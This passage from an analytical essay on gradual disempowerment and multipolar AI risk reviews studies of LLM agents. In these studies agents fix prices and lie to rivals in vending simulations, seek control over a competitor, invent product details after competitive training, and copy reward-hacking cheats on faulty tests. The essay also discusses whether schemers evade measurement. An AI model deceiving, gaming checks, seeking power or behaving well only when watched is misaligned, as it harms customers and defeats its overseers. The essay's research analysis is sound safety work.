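This suggests a less sinister explanation: the agents found a profitable price and tended to stay there. Or they may have recognised a textbook problem and taken "long run" as a hint to cooperate. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that models could learn collusive pricing from published papers and court cases about it. None of these explanations requires an agent to have an aim beyond its firm's profit. The agent doesn't even have to remember that aim, because GPT-4 started every round afresh and received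 the same instruction again, along with its notes. The firm pursued profit steadily for 300 rounds partly because a text file carried those notes from one round to the next.

Customers lose in this market because the firms compete too little, unlike in the production web, where too much competition harms people. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which firms run by language models divided up several product markets without communicating. If automated companies generally behave like this, slow companies will survive more easily, and the competitive pressure that Critch relies on will be weaker than it looks.

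### Vending machines side by side

Fish and colleagues suspect that agents might collude even more if they could communicate. Agents can do so in one version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, which gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-machine version as a test of whether an agent can stay coherent over a very long task. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

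In July 2026 the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

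Sol lied to its competitors, not to its overseers, so this isn't scheming. A trader who only wanted a profitable year could have told the same lies.

An earlier round came closer to the behaviour that worries people about standing objectives. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, instructed to run a business, planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is power-seeking in the ordinary sense, though only over one vending machine. The previous sections treated the step from pursuing profit to seeking control as possible but unproven, and here a model took it without anyone suggesting it.

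In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. Five runs are too few to settle much, but they don't support the idea that competition automatically rewards the least scrupulous model. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

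The models may have behaved this way only because they treated the tests as a game. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Vending-Bench also instructs models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, and people who lie at poker aren't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. But Fable 5 didn't treat everything as play. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it under another name.

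Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the company similarly suggests that Opus 4.8 turned down collusion because it feared punishment, not because it thought collusion was wrong. If both suggestions are right, the models resemble the AI Christiano and Davidson worry about, which behaves well only when checked. But a few lines of written reasoning are weak evidence for this.

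### Training on whatever wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the results of competition, whereas the vending-machine agents learned nothing permanent from winning or losing. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. The model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about each version. They explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

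The table gives the results of the second method. A model that was no better than before would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
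| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Overall, behaviour got worse in nine of their ten comparisons. The gains seen with simulated people also appeared with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

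The deception could arise without anyone intending it. In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained model wrote that the case was silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description. Customers like specific details, so training favours them, including invented ones. This closely resembles the hitchhiking that could spread neglect of people through an economy. The model doesn't need an aim to keep inventing details, because the habit is now in its parameters.

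The effects are smaller than the title, which refers to Alexander's demon, suggests. Qwen produced about one extra misleading sales pitch in every 280. Success and dishonesty also didn't always increase together. Qwen's pitches became less honest although it hardly sold any more, and Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. Perhaps almost any further training makes a small model less likely to stick to the facts. Training another copy on the losing messages would help to test this, because if that copy became just as dishonest, competition wouldn't be the cause.

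### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that copy what they see can also spread a bad habit that doesn't help any of them win. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

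When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents who later saw in the record a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid traced the high first-round figure to a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when Vaid removed it from their instructions. The agents may have inferred that their user really wanted code that passed the tests, despite the official rule. On this reading, they were trying to be helpful and guessed wrong.

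Some of the evidence supports this. Among gpt-4.1 agents, a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut it from 96 to 68 per cent. But 68 per cent is still high, given that those agents knew the auditors had punished what they were copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid's other explanation is that agents who have been failing a test learn a method from the record, which contains code that passes it.

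Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Imitation may not explain all of that, because some agents also cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

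The habit of cheating didn't last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The team's tendency to cheat was mostly in the shared record, so it could disappear when the record was deleted, but it would persist in a company that never deletes its records.

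One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is the kind of swap test that Critch recommends. The team, the record and the incentives stayed the same, and changing the model took cheating from nearly universal to zero, which counts against the view that roles matter more than agents. Vaid mentions another study in which a slightly older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. But the result makes it hard to argue that the agents' own dispositions don't matter.

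### How much people already hand over

Gradual disempowerment also depends on how people respond to AI. The best measurements come from an analysis of 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that risked leaving someone with a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that weren't really their own, or a course of action that went against their values. Two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

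learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* reports severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with rates of about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even at the lowest rate, a billion conversations would include nearly 170,000 severe cases.

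Claude's task in each conversation was to help the user, so these cases require only a local objective. The AI may not always have been at fault. A separate summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* (2026), stresses that the problem comes from how users and AI interact, not from manipulation alone. Some of these users may have been relying on Claude sensibly, just as people have always asked friends what to say to an angry partner. The study measured the potential for harm in conversations, not whether anyone ended up with less control over their life.

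According to the same summary, users often liked the guidance at first and later regretted acting on it. That would be a serious problem if companies trained their models on users' ratings, because they would be training models to give advice in the way El and Zou trained them to write sales pitches. Davidson's twenty companies that sell flattering AI could then reach the outcome he describes without planning to.

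Someone who lets a chatbot write a break-up message can still vote, strike and own shares. To assess the larger claim, we would want to know whether the same people hand over more decisions each year, whether officials and managers also do this, and whether they could stop.

### What a longer test would need

In all of these experiments, somebody could switch the agents off. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that failures can arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. Most of the experiments took place in the first setting, but the production web would develop in an open environment.

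The experiments were also short. The longest covered a simulated year, and the businesses with real money ran for about three days. Longer records may come from real companies, since Andon Labs went from one vending machine in Anthropic's office to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Nobody has tested selection over many generations either, although this seems feasible. Researchers could start a few hundred simulated firms, replace the unprofitable firms' software with copies of the profitable firms' software, and repeat until the mix of software stopped changing. Some of the firms should run software that strongly prefers to keep people alive and in charge, a comparison that Critch's stories lack. If those firms died out even when keeping people in charge cost them very little, the case that a catastrophe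 can happen without takeover goals would be much stronger.

It would be harder to test whether people who had come to depend on such firms could still shut them down, because volunteers in an experiment know they can leave.

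## Whether the incoherence objection reaches these scenarios

Many of the agents in these experiments were erratic. One was idle for more than 40 hours despite instructions to make money, and cheating faded when new agents took over the work. The incoherence objection is that AI systems are too erratic to scheme. Erratic behaviour might also be a problem for the scenarios without a schemer, because software that repeatedly stops working is unlikely to push humanity out of the economy.

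### The "hot mess" theory

The objection in its current form comes from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), he pointed out that fears of a takeover usually assume AI will become "supercoherent" as it becomes more intelligent, pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. But people, the most intelligent animals we know of, abandon their plans, want conflicting things and change their minds.

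Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with research training in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 living things, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entities that one group considered more intelligent were mostly the ones the other group considered less coherent. He called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about what was coherent. They may also have mistaken purposes they didn't understand for a lack of purpose. For example, a crow may seem less single-minded than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its reasons.

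### Measuring error incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question many times and separated the consistent part of its error (bias) from the part that changed between attempts (variance). In symbols,

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Error incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

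Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all leading systems in the summer of 2025, along with several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software projects, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

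Error incoherence rose with reasoning length in all of these settings. But long reasoning usually occurs on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the mistakes in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

Model size had no such clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as inconsistent, or slightly more so. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As the models grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the minimum was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

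When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this question as one of the most variable, so answers to a typical question were steadier. Still, a schemer would need a settled view about whether to let people switch it off, and this model didn't seem to have one. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

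### What the measure leaves out

RobertM objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as almost perfectly incoherent because practically all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

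The formula for the software tests has an even odder consequence. Suppose a model passes a certain test in a fraction p of its attempts. Its error is then 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1 and one that passes 99 per cent of the time scores 0.99, so a high score is not a sign of incompetence. This doesn't undermine the finding about longer attempts, because they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

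The measure also ignores consistency within a single attempt. An AI that manages a company might borrow recklessly in one simulation and spend everything on land in the next, so its errors are inconsistent across simulations. But a real company has only one history, in which the AI might pursue its bad plan with determination. One of the study's authors drew a similar distinction in reply to RobertM, saying the team had measured something like "cross-sample error-consistency", not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors in one transcript resemble each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team has since changed "incoherence" in the abstract to "error incoherence", though the conference version still has the original wording.

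The question itself might also explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts. A chemistry question might have one wrong answer that looks right at a glance and two more that look right only after a page of algebra. Longer attempts would then produce more varied mistakes, whoever answered it. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Random behaviour can also be skilful. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left will soon stop scoring, and a commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. An AI that played such a strategy perfectly could look incoherent.

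A single number also combines failures with very different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read hours ago, never look up the fact that would have stopped it, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The distinction matters in business because a company can fix the first problem by repeating the instruction, which costs almost nothing.

RobertM's most serious complaint is that the study can't rule out schemers, because a schemer would seem friendly and make ordinary mistakes while anyone was measuring it. A commenter defending the study replied that its results still count a little against one theory of misalignment, on which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it would fail the same way each time. Frequent random failures suggest that the abilities break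 down too. Even the defender considered this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. The argument seems sound for an AI that doesn't hide its failures, but it doesn't help with one that chooses when to fail.

### How long agents now keep to a task

The models in the study are now more than a year old. The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

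Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, in about 20 months models could finish a job that takes a person a 50-week year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR update behind these figures, that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

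A model that forgot its assignment every hour couldn't do a week's work. But the figure measures how long the work takes a person, and a model may need only an afternoon, so it is weak evidence that a model would keep to a job for months. A model that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable to run a company without staff. A project that needed five such tasks to all succeed would be completed about 3 per cent of the time.

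Progress is also uneven. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The November update added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test at the research group Epoch AI, where six models did tasks from the group's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

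All of this is compatible with the Hot Mess study. Models could fail much less often, which would lengthen their time horizon, and still fail at random, because error incoherence depends on what their failures have in common. For the multipolar scenarios, how often models fail matters more, because an owner considering replacing an employee with AI mainly wants to know how many jobs will go wrong.

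### Assigned aims and hidden aims

An AI system could pursue an assigned aim for a week without having any lasting aim of its own. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that today's models are like this. When a model fails to do what its user wanted, the failure is usually related to the task. The model may follow the instruction too literally, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. Barak thinks models mostly don't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment".

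Inability to plan can't be the whole explanation, since an OpenAI model that Barak mentions refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. But Barak doesn't try to prove that bounded misalignment is the main kind, and he accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models.

One reason to expect assigned aims to be steadier than hidden ones is that somebody keeps repeating them, as happened with the GPT-4 pricing agents. Budgets, job descriptions and calendars similarly remind office workers of their aims. A schemer can't safely write its hidden aim in notes that its overseers read, so it has to arrive at the aim again in every new conversation.

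Keeping a hidden aim from one conversation to the next may not be very hard for a model. Every copy has the same parameters, so if they lead to a hidden aim in one conversation, they may lead to it again in the next, even without memory. Sonnet 4's changing answers about disconnection suggest that this would have been unreliable in 2025. But developers want models that can keep to long tasks, and a model with that skill could use it for its own aims, if it had any. As models improve, the case against scheming will therefore depend more on evidence that they have no plan than on their inability to follow one.

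### What each scenario requires

Scheming and the scenarios without a schemer need different kinds of consistency.

| Requirement | Scheming | Scenarios without a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden plan | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour as a disguise, in every context | Yes | No |
| Secret cooperation between AI systems | Often | No |
| Enough competence to replace people | Enough to take control | Yes |
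| Habits that last long enough for competition to favour them | No | Yes, if competition sets the direction |
| Something that keeps a company's aim in place for years | No | Yes, once the company has no staff |

A program that buys steel from the fastest mill doesn't need to hide anything or coordinate with the mill's software beyond the contract. It can forget everything overnight, because the builder's records show what to buy. So the incoherence objection doesn't apply to these steps at all. It does apply to the parts of the stories that involve takeover goals, such as the DAOs with drones and the companies that appease people until they can safely neglect them, because erratic AI would be bad at both.

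The slower scenarios also need AI that can do people's jobs, so the objection has some force here. But an AI doesn't have to be as coherent as the person it replaces. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an entity achieves is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. Suppose a person has an ability of 1 and applies 80 per cent of it coherently, achieving 0.8. An AI with ten times that ability would achieve 3 even if it applied only 30 per cent coherently. Organisations can also achieve more while being less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more capable.

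Getting rid of the last few people is harder. Suppose an automated company has a process with 100 steps, and its software gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Without checks, the process works only 37 per cent of the time, so the company keeps somebody to find and repair the mistakes. If every company needed a few such people, they could halt the economy by going on strike, as air traffic controllers can ground an airline. Erratic AI could therefore protect human influence even after most jobs had gone, but only until software could repair its own mistakes. That protection would be a serious problem for the production web, whose companies have no staff, and for the claim of Kulveit and colleagues that markets and states could come to need people much less.

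Winter argued that selection through competition requires habits that last, but a habit can be steady over a thousand decisions without showing in each one. The variance between attempts in the Hot Mess study would therefore not stop selection. A tendency that changed with every software update would stop it, but Hägele and colleagues didn't test for this because they measured each model as it was.

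Models from different developers seem to have a lot in common. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, choosing wrong answers at random would produce a match only a third of the time. The similarity was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. If models' habits are as similar as their mistakes, a company could replace one model with another and keep much the same tendencies.

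The company also needs something to keep its aim in place for years. One very coherent program could do this, but rules and records might too. Sohl-Dickstein wonders whether companies' internal rules allow many people to pursue a more coherent goal than any of them could alone, and whether developers should build similar frameworks for AI models. The discursive dilemma shows that a badly designed framework can make a group less coherent than its members.

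### Slight biases in large numbers

Random errors tend to cancel when we add up many decisions. Suppose 10,000 purchasing programs spend slightly more on equipment for other machines, and less on things for people, than their owners want. Each program overspends by $100 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. In thousands of dollars, the bias is 0.1 and the variance is 1, so the error incoherence of one program is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

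For the average of n programs the bias is the same, but the variance falls. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two programs, then

variance of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average of 10,000 programs with independent errors | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Average of 10,000 programs with a correlation of 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0501 | 0.83 |

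If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single program overspends on about 54 days in 100, which looks almost random and which its owner would hardly notice. But the 10,000 programs together overspend by about $1 million a day. If the errors are also independent, this total is largely predictable, staying between $0.8 million and $1.2 million on about 95 days in 100.

Programs that use the same model or read the same news will tend to make the same errors on the same day. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives the daily total a standard deviation of about $2.2 million, and on roughly a third of days the programs together spend too little on machines instead of too much. Shared errors that change at random every day still cancel out over time, and the error incoherence of the average over 250 working days is only about 0.02. But a quirk in a model that everybody uses for years pushes the economy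 in one direction just as a bias would, although nobody could have predicted the direction.

Hägele and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale. When they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They doubt averaging would be practical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo its actions and try again.

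Averaging is the wrong model where one error is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the flash war, 9,999 detection systems that raised no alarm would not cancel out one false alarm. Averaging is also wrong for a chain of dependent steps, where errors accumulate. If companies grow at different rates, the fastest-growing ones eventually make up most of the economy, so the initial average is a poor guide to the result. And when agents imitate each other, as the cheating agents did, one agent's random mistake can spread to all of them. Averaging suits large numbers of small, separate decisions, such as what to buy, whom to hire and which video to recommend. Much of gradual disempowerment consists of decisions like these.

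### Losing control of many incoherent systems

Sohl-Dickstein didn't intend the objection to dismiss every AI catastrophe. A footnote in his hot mess essay lists dangers that seemed to him at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. In one of them, which is close to the production web, AI outcompetes people at every job and AI-run companies grow rich, while people live on their savings until they can no longer afford food and shelter.

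Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, describes a "slippery slope" on which AI systems gradually come to run companies and government agencies, negotiate trade agreements with one another and tell political candidates what to say. People end up as "passive passengers". He wasn't sure this would be a bad life, but if society moved in a bad direction, people couldn't change it. Laws could require human involvement in many decisions, but he expected such jobs to feel silly and to put the country requiring them at a disadvantage. He listed this scenario separately from superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, which he considered improbable. He later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was worryingly plausible.

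He did see one advantage in incoherent AI, that its faults are obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent schemer might seem cooperative until it turned on us. This is less reassuring when the danger comes from many systems together. In the illustration, a program's random errors are easy to see, but its bias is not. Someone would have to check about 400 of its decisions, knowing the right answer for each, before the bias was twice as large as the average error that chance would typically produce.

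Barak uses "hot mess" to describe a catastrophe with no single cause, not the AI. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be in this way. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in an attack, and a frightened government restricts the best models to laboratories and national security work. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first while it believes it is ahead. A few unauthorised actions by misaligned models contribute, but no AI plans to take over. People make the worst decisions in this story, so it better supports the idea that a catastrophe could happen without a scheming AI than the idea that automation itself would push people out.

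### What the scenarios give up in exchange

A schemer has its own reason to remove people from control. Without a schemer, the scenarios need either a bias that the AI systems share or competition that favours companies that lean in one direction.

A shared bias could be ordinary. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that the second part will dominate as models become more capable and the other kinds of error shrink. A program that learned to maximise clicks has this kind of bias, and making it more coherent would only make it better at getting clicks. Sohl-Dickstein makes a similar point about institutions, many of which work only because people pursue the official target inefficiently. Candidates for president are supposed to win votes by governing well, but someone who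 pursued votes with perfect efficiency might lie and sabotage rivals' good policies. So the Hot Mess study gives no reason to dismiss the multipolar scenarios, which depend on a kind of error that is among Hägele and colleagues' main concerns.

But the objection from Christiano and Davidson applies here too, because an AI that was trying to do what its owner wanted would notice that clicks were a poor measure of it and would say so. A defender of the scenarios might answer that AI systems will be too erratic to give reliable warnings, but this answer is weak because owners can put the same question to an AI a hundred times, or to ten different AIs, and compare the replies. Asking does nothing irreversible, so averaging works better here than almost anywhere else. Averaging would leave only shared errors, such as a habit of flattery or a blind spot that every model has. Gradient Institute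 warns that people may take agreement between similar models for confirmation, so a shared error could easily mislead an owner who asked all ten. But AIs that consistently told owners what they wanted to hear would be misaligned in just the way Davidson describes.

Barak's view of today's models makes the difficulty worse for the scenarios. If a model and the model monitoring it share no hidden aim, they won't collude, and people can catch more failures by adding monitors. Barak also doubts that a moderate level of misalignment would last once AI systems help build their successors. He expects it to grow or shrink, much as Davidson does, and is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough.

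Competition could supply the direction even if the systems shared no bias at the start, but erratic software would slow the process. Suppose one of two rival companies grows 1 percentage point a year faster on average, while the growth of each varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The faster company's expected lead would take about 800 years to equal one standard deviation of luck. With thousands of companies, the luck would average out and the advantage would show much sooner, but regional utilities and makers of advanced chips have far fewer competitors.

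Competent software with a slight shared bias is easier to believe in than a plan that AI systems keep hidden through every conversation. But the incoherence objection, which these scenarios avoid, is likely to weaken anyway as AI improves. They face another objection that is likely to get stronger, which is that software able to run a mine, a bank and a construction company for years without human help would also be very good at telling its owners where this was heading, if they asked and it was honest.
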